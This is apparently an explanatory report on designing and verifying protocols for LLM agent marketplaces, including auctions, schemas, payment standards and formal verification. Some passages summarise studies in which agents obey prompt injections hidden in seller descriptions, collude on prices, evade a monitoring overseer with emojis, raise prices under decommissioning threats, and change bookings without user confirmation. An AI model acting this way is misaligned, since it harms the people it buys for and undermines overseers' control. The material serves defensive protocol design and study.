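Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found this habit in every model they tested. They built a simulated market at Microsoft in which assistant agents shopped on behalf of customers and service agents sold on behalf of businesses. The assistants could search for businesses, exchange free-text messages with them and pay. Businesses also sent typed order proposals listing the items, quantities and prices, and an assistant accepted a proposal by sending a payment that cited its identifier.

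The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order missing even one of these was worth nothing to the customer.

When the assistants received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered performance further. Going from three search results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result.

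Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Bansal and colleagues suggest that talking to more unsuitable businesses raised the chance that a bad proposal would arrive early, when the assistants were most likely to accept it.

Assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The advantage was smaller in at least one case, about 4.5-fold, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

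These figures show which proposals the assistants chose, but not how much customers lost as a result. Still, they give a business a reason to spend money on answering faster instead of lowering its price.

The newer models in *SocialReasoning-Bench* usually didn't just accept the first offer, but each faced only one seller, so we don't know whether they would still favor the fastest seller if there were several.

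A protocol can remove the race by holding all proposals until a fixed time and delivering them together in random order. The order should be random because some models favor a particular position in a list. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses, Qwen3-4B chose the third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference. If the offers differ only in price, ordinary code can pick the cheapest one, so no model has to compare them.

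### Text inside fields

Even a strict schema usually has some free-text fields, such as a product's name and description. If a language model reads those fields, a seller can use them to mislead it or inject instructions.

Bansal and colleagues tested this by putting manipulative text in the descriptions of some businesses. Three versions used persuasion, with fake awards, invented customer reviews or false warnings about competitors. Two others used prompt injection, one mild and one that claimed there was an emergency.

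Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also fairly robust, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini when it was choosing restaurants. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and often sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses when given injected instructions. Fake awards and reviews also led GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to buy from these businesses.

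The assistants saw these descriptions in their search results before any negotiation began, so limiting the negotiation to typed offers would not have protected them.

Huang and colleagues later looked for persuasive claims that a person would find absurd. They had a model generate about 30,000 bargaining strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on unrelated subjects, and gave the strategies to buyer agents in a market for coffee beans. Each bean cost the seller $4 and was worth $8 to the buyer. The agents made structured offers but could attach messages to them.

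Without these strategies, all 1,000 negotiations between two GPT-5.1 agents ended with a deal that benefited both sides. With them, sellers accepted a loss in 0.2% of negotiations when they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% on GPT-5.1 and 17.1% on Qwen3-4B. Some buyers claimed that a payment system could not go above a certain price. A buyer could make the same claim in a text field for payment terms.

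A price check would have blocked every loss that Huang and colleagues counted, because they defined a loss as a price below the seller's $4. The check would not stop a false description from making a camera look more valuable than it is.

Designers can replace many text fields with closed lists. An agent could explain a refusal with a code such as "price too high", which leaves no room for an injected instruction. The agent can still lie, since a buyer willing to pay up to $100 can answer an $80 offer with "price too high".

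Names and descriptions are harder to replace, because an unusual item may not fit any list. A separate model could read the description and fill in typed values for the camera's condition, defects and accessories, and only those values would reach the agent that bargains. A misleading description could still lead this model to enter wrong values, but the model would not have access to the buyer's limit and could not accept an offer.

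### False names and shill bids

A schema can require each message to name its sender, but one person may control several senders. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) studies bidders who use several identities, such as different email addresses, in auctions for packages of items. Honest bidding is normally a best move under the VCG rule, but the paper shows that this is no longer guaranteed when bidders can use false names.

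Suppose a shop auctions a camera and a lens under VCG rules. A studio would pay $100 for the pair and a filmmaker would pay $90, but neither wants one item alone. If both bid honestly, the studio wins and pays $90.

Now the filmmaker opens two accounts. One bids $80 for the camera and the other bids $80 for the lens. Together they beat the studio's $100, so each account wins its item. The payments are:

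```
camera account:  100 − 80 = 20
lens account:    100 − 80 = 20
```

The filmmaker gets the pair for $40 and gains $50. The shop loses $50 in revenue, and the surplus falls by $10 because the pair goes to the bidder who values it less.

Yokoo and colleagues also proved that no auction for packages can always be both fully efficient and immune to false names. The shop could stop the filmmaker by selling the camera and lens only as a pair. But it then couldn't sell them separately when one buyer wanted just the camera and another just the lens, which would be the better outcome.

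*Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction in which honest bidding remains optimal even when bidders can use false names. In simulations, it produced more surplus than always selling everything as one bundle, but it does not guarantee full efficiency.

Sellers can also use extra accounts to bid on their own items and raise the price, which is called shill bidding. Suppose two buyers with limits of $100 and $72 compete for the camera in a rising auction. The first buyer should win at about $72. If the seller's second account stays in until $95, that buyer pays $95 instead.

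The seller takes a risk, because if the buyer's limit had been $90, the seller would have won its own camera and lost the sale. A shill bid made without knowing the buyer's limit works like a higher minimum price, so it gains nothing on average if the seller has already set the best minimum. But a seller that has learned the limit by probing can bid just below that limit.

Platforms can verify identities or require a deposit from every account, which makes false names harder to use but also discourages honest bidders. Yokoo, in *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms*, considers it virtually impossible to identify every participant on the internet, so a protocol should not depend on doing so.

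### Messages in the digits of a bid

A price can also contain a message to other bidders. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how companies did this in US auctions of radio licenses. The auctions sold many licenses at once, and everyone could see the bids. Some bidders ended a bid with the number of another market. For example, a company could bid $2,150,264 to tell a rival to stay out of market 264. Bidders also retaliated against rivals by bidding up licenses those rivals wanted.

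In the auction that Cramton and Schwartz examined most closely, only a small fraction of bidders commonly signaled in these ways, but they won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it overall. The signals may not explain the whole saving, since prices were similar in markets with and without signaling.

In 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Mercury PCS $650,000 for revealing its strategy in the last digits of its bids. The FCC later made bidders choose from nine fixed increments, which left much less room for coded messages.

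The same remedy works for the camera's price field. There are 4,001 prices from $60.00 to $100.00 in whole cents, enough to carry almost 12 bits of information per offer. Steps of $5 leave only nine prices, or about three bits. Agents could still spread a longer message over several offers, so the protocol would also have to limit how many they can send.

### Sellers that keep prices high together

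Language models may try to coordinate when they have a chat channel, even if nobody asks them to. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with five buyers and five sellers over 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In one experiment, the sellers could message each other in half of the sessions.

Sellers with a chat channel asked for higher and more similar prices. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Sellers' total profit averaged $451 with messages and $613 without. These figures imply roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, so both sides probably lost many deals because sellers held out for high prices. The profit estimates are also very uncertain because each condition had only ten sessions.

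In another experiment, an overseer agent limited all the sellers to five-character messages if it caught them colluding. The sellers kept trying to coordinate, using symbols such as a down arrow and emojis, but the average trade price fell to $86.24. When a fictional chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that did not keep their profit margins up, the price rose to about $96 with or without the overseer.

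Language models can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, seeing only past prices and their own sales and profits. Lee prompted them to maximize long-run profit and did not mention coordination. With a unit cost of $1, competing sellers would be expected to charge about $1.33 and a cartel about $2.05.

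Each of the four models was its company's cheapest and ran with reasoning at its lowest setting. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a cartel would have earned. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek Flash. GPT-5 nano sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted above even the cartel's level, which lost them too many sales.

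When rivals charge the cartel price of $2.05, a seller that dropped to $1.50 would raise its profit for that round by about 70%. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which planting thoughts about price wars in the agents' reasoning led them to charge more. This suggests that models may avoid undercutting because it could start a price war.

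Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. In Lee's markets, adding Gemini tended to raise collusion and adding Claude tended to lower it. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini opened at the highest price but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude in mixed markets because they slightly undercut it.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion (2026)* found that an explicit instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to $1.03–$1.05, close to cost. But sellers write their own agents' prompts, and a seller that profits from high prices has no reason to add one.

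The buyer can also set a price ceiling or invite more sellers, and the protocol can keep past bids secret. Each of Lee's sellers could see every rival's prices from the last 20 rounds. Without that record, they would find it harder to follow a leader or notice who had undercut them, though Lee did not test this.

### What a schema closes, narrows and leaves alone

This table assumes a strict schema with typed offers and no chat. The last column lists measures that could reduce what remains:

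| Channel | Effect of the schema | What could help further |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Closes it | None needed |
| Text in fields | Narrows it if closed lists replace words | A separate model that reads descriptions |
| Codes in prices | Narrows it if prices move in fixed steps | A cap on the number of offers |
| Probing | Narrows it if every offer is binding | An acceptance price below the real limit |
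| Extreme openings | Leaves it alone, unless the schema limits the price range | Simultaneous first offers |
| Feigned patience | Leaves it alone | A cost for each round |
| Answering first | Leaves it alone | Delivering all proposals together |
| False names and shill bids | Leaves it alone | Identity checks and deposits |
| Collusion through prices | Leaves it alone | More sellers and secret past bids |

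## Proving and checking that a protocol works as intended

A platform that hides past bids or caps the number of offers needs software that follows those rules in every case, including cases nobody thought to test. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover all the cases at once. A principal might want proof of three separate things:

| What to prove | Example from the camera sale | Usual method |
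|---|---|---|
| The exchange always ends in a clear state | Both agents record the same price, or both record no deal | Model checking |
| The software computes the stated outcome | The lowest ask wins and receives the second-lowest ask | A proof assistant |
| Honest play is in each agent's interest | No seller gains by asking for more than its cost | Strategic logic or a proof assistant |

None of these implies the others. A protocol can ensure that every exchange ends cleanly and still reward lying, and a strategy-proof auction can run on faulty software.

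### Exploring every possible exchange

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Alternating offers for the camera make a small example. Suppose the seller opens, and the agents can make up to eight offers in whole dollars from $60 to $100:

| State | Number of states | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | The seller makes an offer |
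| An offer is open, with a given turn and price | 8 × 41 = 328 | The other agent accepts, exits or (before turn eight is used) counters |
| Deal at a given price | 41 | None |
| No deal | 1 | None |

A checker could go through all 371 states almost instantly. We might ask it to confirm two properties:

- **Safety:** the agents never record different outcomes.
- **Termination:** every exchange reaches a deal or no deal.

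The protocol terminates if the agents keep taking their turns, because each offer raises the turn number and the rules end the negotiation at turn eight. An agent that goes silent would leave an offer open forever, so the rules also need a time limit.

The table assumes that messages arrive instantly. Real messages take time, and a realistic model has to include the ones still in transit. Suppose the rules also let the seller replace its own offer while it waits for a reply:

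1. The seller offers $85.
2. The buyer sends "accept" and records a deal at $85.
3. Before the acceptance arrives, the seller changes its offer to $90.
4. The acceptance arrives, and the seller records a deal at $90.

A model checker would report this sequence as a counterexample to the safety property. If each acceptance had to quote an offer number, the seller could no longer record $90, but it could reject the acceptance as out of date while the buyer still recorded a purchase. Strict turns remove this problem because the seller can't send anything until the buyer replies. The time limit reintroduces it, because an acceptance can still be in transit when the seller times out. One solution is a shared gateway that decides which message came first. Neither agent records a deal until the gateway confirms it.

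Checking quickly becomes slower as systems grow. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) describes a test by Dennis and colleagues of a simple sealed-bid auction. The checker had to confirm that the highest bidder would eventually believe it had won. This took just over an hour with four bidders and three possible bids each, which is only 81 combinations of bids.

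*Verification of Relational Multiagent Systems with Data Types (Extended Version)* (2014) also prepares Contract Net for this kind of check, by translating it into rules for an initiator and its participants in a framework built for verification. A checker can use the translation, but the translation does not itself prove that Contract Net always ends properly. For example, a contractor that wins a task and never reports back would leave the manager waiting unless the manager also sets a deadline for the report.

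### Protocols defined by what each agent knows

Munindar Singh's Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL) specifies what an agent must know before it can send a message, instead of the order of messages. *Langshaw* (2026) includes a short example that fits the camera sale:

```
Seller → Buyer:  Offer  [out ID key, out item, out price]
Buyer → Seller:  Accept [in ID key, in item, in price, out done]
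Buyer → Seller:  Reject [in ID key, in item, in price, out done]
```

The sender must already know any value marked "in", and it sets any value marked "out" for the first time. The buyer therefore can't accept before it has received a price. Accept and Reject both set "done", and no value can change once an agent has set it, so the buyer can send only one of them.

The ID is a key that identifies one run of the protocol. Two messages in the same run cannot carry conflicting information, a requirement that *Kiko* (2026) calls information integrity. A seller that wants $90 instead of $85 has to start a new run with a new ID, so it can't mistake acceptance of the old offer for acceptance of the new one. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) notes that BSPL also works without any guarantee about the order in which messages arrive.

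A designer can still write a bad protocol in BSPL. Suppose we add a Withdraw message that lets the seller set "done" too. The buyer could accept just as the seller withdraws, and "done" would then have two values. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) describes Tango, a checker that finds such faults. In a buggy purchase protocol, Tango found that agents could set "paid" more than once, and it also produced an exchange that ended in deadlock. Tango saves time by ignoring differences in order that don't matter, so for the correct version of the purchase protocol it needed to examine only one of 12 complete sequences.

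### An auction with verified code

An exchange can run to completion and still give the camera to the wrong bidder. *Sound auction specification and implementation* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem for package auctions under the VCG rule. It uses Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof).

Their proof files, which Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2025) describe in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) Auctions*, establish several facts for any valid set of bids:

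- The auction has exactly one outcome, even when bids tie.
- It allocates only available items, only to participants, and never gives the same item to two of them.
- No participant pays a negative price.
- The algorithm finds the outcome that the textbook definition prescribes.

The last theorem links two versions of the auction. The textbook version defines the winning allocation as the one with the highest total value, but doesn't include a method for finding it. Caminati and colleagues wrote this version because it was easier to reason about, and also wrote an algorithm that a computer could run. They proved the two equivalent, so everything they proved about the textbook version also applied to the algorithm. Isabelle then translated the algorithm into Scala, a programming language that works with existing Java software.

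A user still has to trust Isabelle and its translator. The code that reads bids from a database and displays the results is also unverified, as Caminati and colleagues warned in 2013. The version of the algorithm they described that year listed every possible allocation. The shop's auction of a camera and a lens to three bidders has only nine allocations, but an auction of 20 items to ten bidders would have 10^20.

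The theorem about prices also depends on the direction of trade. In the camera procurement auction, seller A's payment was −$68 because A received money, so that auction would need its own proof. None of the theorems covers incentives.

### Proving that honesty is best

Strategic logics can express what agents are able to achieve against others. In Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published in 2002, we could write this about the camera sale:

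```
⟨⟨buyer⟩⟩ G (buyer has paid at most 100)
```

It means that the buyer has a strategy that keeps its payment at or below $100 at all times, whatever the seller does. Strategy-proofness needs more than this, because it compares two strategies against the same opponents. Strategy Logic can refer to individual strategies. With numerical gains added, the claim for seller A in an auction is roughly:

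```
for every strategy s of A and every combination t of rival strategies:
    A's gain from (honest, t)  ≥  A's gain from (s, t)
```

The time needed to check a protocol depends on the logic. For ATL, it grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states multiplies with each added bidder. Four bidders who can each bid any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $100 have about 104 million combinations of bids. Checking is much harder for Strategy Logic in general, because the time can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height as formulas become more complex.

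Some questions about a protocol can be hard to answer even when the logic used to describe it is simple. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (2025) studies auctions in which sellers give buyers incentives to bring in their friends. A computer can check a statement about a given auction in polynomial time, but deciding whether any series of incentives would achieve the sellers' shared goal is NP-complete.

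Simplifying the model of a protocol can make it fast to check. Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos used the model checker SPIN on a second-price auction, removing variables that didn't affect the result and replacing exact bids with categories such as "higher than the bidder's value". *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that this let them verify strategy-proofness for any number of bidders in a quarter of a second. The method worked because a bidder's gain in that auction depends on few variables, but package auctions are harder to simplify.

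A proof assistant can check an auction without listing the bids. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, gave what they describe as the first formal proof that honesty is optimal under the VCG rule. They wrote the calculation of a bidder's gain as a program and compared two runs. The bidder reports its true value in one run and any value in the other, while everyone else's bids stay the same. If the honest run never produces a smaller gain, the auction is strategy-proof. Automatic solvers completed most of the proof, and the researchers finished a few difficult steps by hand.

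They mainly studied a more complicated mechanism that can turn any allocation algorithm into a protocol where each participant does best on average by being honest, provided the others are honest. One proof covers every algorithm a designer might use.

A proof for the exact VCG rule may not apply to an auction that only approximates it. Bai, Tadjouddine and Guo (2014), in *Enabling Automatic Certification of Online Auctions*, point out that with *n* bidders, the auctioneer has to solve *n* + 1 hard optimization problems exactly. If the auctioneer uses an approximate method to save time, honest bidding may no longer be optimal.

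### Certificates that a bidder can check

Finding a proof can take months, but checking one is usually quick. Bai and colleagues proposed that an auction house publish its rules in machine-readable form, with a proof of any property it claims. A buyer's agent would download both and run the proof through its own checker before deciding whether to join and how to bid. The auction house would need to find each proof only once, and every bidder could reuse it. At publication, Bai and colleagues had not yet proved that their translation from the published rules into the checker's language was sound.

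Certificates could help because people often distrust sound advice to report their preferences honestly. Barthe and colleagues cite a system that matches psychology students in Israel with graduate programs. Honest reporting was optimal, but nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences.

*A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design* (Jouvelot and Gallego Arias, 2022) presents a library of such proofs in the proof assistant Coq, covering fixed prices, second-price auctions and several versions of VCG. Bidders can recheck the proofs with a checker of their choice, so they don't have to trust the designer's copy. Coq's core checker has about 10,000 lines of code, but its developers did not design it to withstand hostile input. An agent that downloads proofs from strangers should therefore run the checker in isolation.

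For some simple mechanisms, a computer is guaranteed to find the certificate quickly. Barthe and colleagues describe work by Brânzei and Procaccia, who represented mechanisms for choosing a location along a line as decision trees and found that a standard optimization method could verify honesty in polynomial time.

A certificate covers the published rules, but the auctioneer might run different ones. The sealed-bid schema in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* offers partial protection. Each bidder sends a hash computed from its bid and a random number, and later reveals both. This shows whether the bidder changed its bid after sending the hash.

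The schema sends the auctioneer the actual bid along with its hash at the start, so the auctioneer could invent a rival bid just below it. Sending only the hash until bidding closes would prevent this, though a dishonest auctioneer could still submit several fake hashes and reveal whichever bid suited it best.

### Checking messages as they arrive

A platform can also enforce rules during a negotiation. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao put a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the two agents. The proxy checks each message against a schema and a list of invariants (conditions that must always hold, such as consecutive turn numbers). If a message breaks a firm rule, the proxy returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, the proxy adds a warning and forwards it. The proxy also logs every message and decision.

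One of the stated invariants would wreck ordinary bargaining if the proxy applied it literally. For each issue, the shares that the two agents claim in their latest proposals must add up to no more than 1. Suppose we express the camera's price as a share of the range from $60 to $100. A seller asking for $95 claims 35/40 of that range, and a buyer bidding $70 claims 30/40:

```
35/40 + 30/40 = 1.625
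```

The proxy would block the buyer's bid and every other bid below $95. The buyer could only meet the seller's opening price or leave, so the protocol would become a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The condition makes sense for a final deal, but while agents are still bargaining, their claims normally add up to more than 1 because they disagree about how to divide the total.

Another invariant requires a reason code if an agent's offers get worse for itself two turns in a row. Albayaydh and Zhao meant this to catch confused agents, but it would also flag a buyer that bids $70, $74 and $78. That buyer is conceding, which is how most negotiations reach a deal. The monotonic concession rule would work better, since it allows concessions.

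Model checking the rules beforehand could have exposed the first problem by showing that the agents could not reach a deal below the seller's opening price. The trial results don't include how often the proxy intervened, so it is unclear whether the tested version enforced either invariant as written.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) is stricter and offers the model only the moves that are legal in the current state. Before an agent runs, the software checks that every state is reachable and has some path to an ending. It also limits computing and tool use, since a model might never take that path.

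Sikaroudi tested this on airline customer service, where an agent needs an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. Simulated customers first refused to confirm and told the agent to "just do it". An ordinary agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The restricted agent made none, but this was guaranteed because the software and the evaluation used the same test for "yes". The more useful findings are how often the ordinary agent broke the rule and that the two agents' success rates did not differ significantly.

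A buyer's agent could use the same method for the camera by leaving "accept" out of the model's options while the seller's price is above $100.

### Payment and messaging protocols

After the agents agree on a price, one of them has to pay. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined four protocols: x402, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). They used Tamarin, a prover that covers any number of simultaneous sessions and an attacker who can intercept, change and replay messages. They also assumed that the paying agent might misbehave.

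Researchers checked 86 cases, of which 46 reproduced known problems or tested the method and 40 were new findings. For each violation, they added the missing condition to the model and proved that the repaired version worked.

In one MPP case, a server records a charge, but its response gets lost. When the agent sends the request again, the server charges it again, so the buyer pays twice for one request even though each step is allowed. The fix is to store the result of each request, so that a retry returns the stored result instead of creating a new charge.

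AP2 uses signed mandates to prove what the user authorized. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that both the purchase mandate and the payment mandate contain a digest of the merchant's signed checkout, so a payment mandate for one checkout should fail on another. But Jiang and colleagues found that a developer using AP2's software kit could leave out the check against the final checkout, leaving the implementation without this protection.

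All 13 new x402 findings were reproducible in Coinbase's implementation, and five in all three implementations tested. In most of the remaining cases, the other two implementations lacked the relevant feature. Jiang and colleagues caution that Tamarin can't prove they translated the written specifications correctly.

Other studies cover the messages agents exchange before they pay. *AgentRFC* (2026) analyzes A2A together with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. When the same software connects the two protocols, a prompt injection that enters through MCP can expand the authority one agent delegates to another over A2A. Checking each protocol separately could miss this. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) covers five protocols, including these two, and turns the sequences its checker finds into tests of real software.

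### Proofs written by AI

Language models have already written machine-checked proofs about auctions. In Garg's *EconCSLib* (2026), a language model translates economics and computer science papers into the proof language Lean, which checks every step. The library contains 20 complete papers and almost a million lines of code. Its auction section includes proofs about strategy-proofness and VCG-style allocation. Translating one paper used about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription, so the cost of writing proofs is now a minor obstacle.

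The remaining difficulty is stating the right theorem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the paper's author intended. Garg reports that errors are most common at this stage, so the library puts each paper's definitions and theorems in a short file that a person can review without reading the proofs.

A correct theorem can also leave out something that matters. A proof that honest bidding is optimal under VCG may depend on every account belonging to a separate bidder, but the filmmaker who used two accounts to buy the camera and lens would still gain $50.

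*MASTA* (2026) applies a similar approach to security protocols. Its language-model agents read a description of a protocol in ordinary language, model the protocol in Tamarin and extract the security requirements to prove. If the agents miss a requirement, Tamarin won't check it.

### Whether a model plays as the theory assumes

Some proofs hold no matter what the agents do. If a gateway blocks every payment above $100, even a confused or manipulated model can't exceed that limit. A proof of strategy-proofness gives weaker protection, because it identifies the best move without showing that a model will make it. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction, only one of the two models reliably made the best move.

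The right bidder still won every time, so a platform monitoring only outcomes would have missed the difference. Sikaroudi found the same problem with airline bookings. In one set of tests, eight of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the final booking was correct.

Proofs also leave out much of the market around an auction. Caminati and colleagues noted that the most prominent auction failures often come from threats, collusion or badly chosen conditions. In one example, the seller of two licenses sets the minimum price of the second at whatever the first sells for. Software that implemented this auction perfectly would still let a bidder bid so high for the first license that only a monopolist could afford the second.

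The same tools can verify ordinary code that submits the principal's limit, but no proof about the auction covers a language model's estimate of what the camera is worth.

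## Who writes the protocol and who gains from it

Software can follow a protocol perfectly while the protocol itself favors one side. Keep the camera's traders and their limits as they were, and change one rule at a time:

| Rule | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of offers, when the seller opens | Nine instead of eight | The seller's best opening price rises from $71.99 to $89.21 |
| Who is admitted | The platform shuts seller B out of the second-price auction | The buyer pays $75 instead of $68 |
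| Default values | The form preselects fast delivery for $10, which this buyer doesn't need | The buyer loses $10 and the seller gains $5 |
| Which issues exist | The schema has no right of return | The parties lose $7 of surplus on average |
| Fees | The platform takes $8 a sale | The parties divide $32 instead of $40 |

An efficiency figure would not show the second change, because seller A still supplies the camera and the surplus is still $40. But $7 of that surplus has moved from the buyer to A, so A would pay the platform up to $7 to keep B out.

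It matters less who formally pays the fee when the parties can negotiate the price. If they evenly split what is left after the fee, each gains $16, with a price of $84 if the seller pays the fee and $76 if the buyer does. At a posted price of $80, they can't adjust the price, so whoever pays the fee bears all of it. Either way, the fee rules out any sale with a surplus below $8.

Seeing rivals' offers is also valuable. Under first-price rules, the three sellers asked for $73.33, $78.67 and $83.33. If the platform shows A's ask to B first, B can ask for $73.32 and win, although B's camera cost $8 more than A's. B gains $5.32, the buyer saves a cent, and the surplus falls to $32. The sellers would adjust their asks once they knew the rule, but A would have less reason to take part.

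### Unscripted and unrestricted agents

Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, distinguish unscripted communication, in which agents can discuss anything without a fixed format, from unrestricted communication, in which an agent can deal with any other agent. Technology makes unscripted communication possible, but whether communication is unrestricted depends on market structure and governance.

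The argument starts with platforms such as Amazon and Expedia, which create value partly by standardizing how buyers and sellers interact. Amazon requires sellers to follow its formats and pay referral fees in return for access to its customers. If a buyer's agent could explain what it wants to any seller's agent, both sides would need a platform's format less. Platforms would still help find sellers, check them and settle disputes, but switching between platforms would be easy, so competition should reduce their profits.

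Market power could prevent this. A company that gives away assistants could limit which businesses they contact, creating what Rothschild and colleagues call an "agentic walled garden". Their early example is Meta, which launched free service agents for business pages in March 2025, but only on its own platforms. The alternative is a "web of agents", in which people and businesses control their own agents and any agent can deal with any other.

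Rothschild explains in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* why a platform might choose the walled garden. Large platforms have had advantages in data, computing power and ease of communication. If agents weaken the first two, customers will stay mainly because communication is difficult, and a platform can keep it difficult by restricting whom agents talk to.

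This is a forecast about a market that barely exists, and it comes from researchers at Microsoft, which sells agents and competes with several of the platforms in question. The distinction is still useful, because limiting what agents can express is a separate decision from limiting who can take part:

| | Any agent can join | The operator chooses who joins |
|---|---|---|
| **Free text** | An open web of agents | A walled garden with chat |
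| **Typed offers** | A public exchange with a published schema | A marketplace with its own forms |

A principal can therefore give up free text without accepting a gatekeeper, but somebody still has to write the schema. Publishing it lets other companies build compatible markets, but the schema may still lack fields that buyers want.

### The case for a gatekeeper

Rothschild and colleagues note that closed platforms can filter out fraudulent agents, make good ones easier to find and insure customers against an agent's mistakes. An open web would need other ways to do all of this, and it would need many companies and governments to agree on standards.

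Admission checks can also make free text safer. In the earlier estimate, an agent that obeyed 57% of injected instructions did worse with free text than with typed offers once one counterpart in 21 was an attacker. A platform that keeps attackers below that rate could therefore allow free text. Because screening can partly replace typed offers, the case for typed offers is stronger in more open markets.

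Sellers have their own reasons to want control. An agent that signs in with its principal's password can do anything the principal can, and the seller may not know it is dealing with software. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI browser that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts, accusing the company of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

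A shared standard would also reduce the work of connecting shops to assistants, whoever owns it. Google's *Under the Hood* describes businesses building a separate connection for every place where customers shop. With 1,000 shops and ten assistants, that could mean 10,000 connections. With one standard, each shop and assistant would implement it once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

### What the current standards allow

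The commerce standards of late 2026 mostly help agents buy things at the seller's price. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), or UCP, has a "negotiation protocol", but the parties don't negotiate prices with it. They use it to work out which features and versions both of them support. The shop compares its own list with the agent's and keeps what they have in common. Suppose the camera buyer's agent supported an invented extension for counter-offers:

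```
shop supports:    checkout, delivery options, discount codes
agent supports:   checkout, delivery options, counter-offers
active:           checkout, delivery options
```

The counter-offer extension is excluded because the shop doesn't support it. Anyone who owns a web domain can define an extension, and Shopify presents the lack of an approval committee as an advantage. But each shop decides whether its customers' agents can haggle. Riley and Zeckhauser proved that a seller that can commit to a price often does better by refusing to haggle, so many shops may never add the extension.

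The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) documentation lists Google, Shopify, Amazon, Walmart, Microsoft, Meta and Stripe among the co-developers. The protocol's features include product search, carts, checkout, discount codes and orders. The seller normally remains the merchant of record, meaning it is financially responsible for the sale. Any agent with a published profile can approach a shop without registering first, although the shop can ask for further credentials. UCP therefore scripts the exchange but leaves access fairly open, a combination missing from the contrast between walled gardens and a web where agents talk freely.

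A governing body controls UCP's core features, and xpay's *UCP — Universal Commerce Protocol* describes a technology council and a governance council. The listed co-developers are all companies. Buyers have some indirect representation, because companies that run assistants want shopping to go well, but those companies may also earn money from sellers.

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a rival standard, ACP, which Stripe says it created with OpenAI and Meta. Through ACP, an agent can browse a catalog, create and update a checkout, and pass on a payment token. According to xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*, ACP covers discounts in the most detail of the three payment and commerce standards it compares. But the seller chooses which discounts to offer, and ACP's listed building blocks don't include a counter-offer.

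Sources disagree about who runs ACP. Eco, a vendor, lists OpenAI and Stripe as the founding maintainers, while xpay adds Meta. The license is open, and anyone can propose changes through a documented process. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol site, a way for assistants to find participating shops is still in development. For now, Stripe, which co-wrote the protocol, handles introductions, and the site gives interested AI platforms a Stripe email address.

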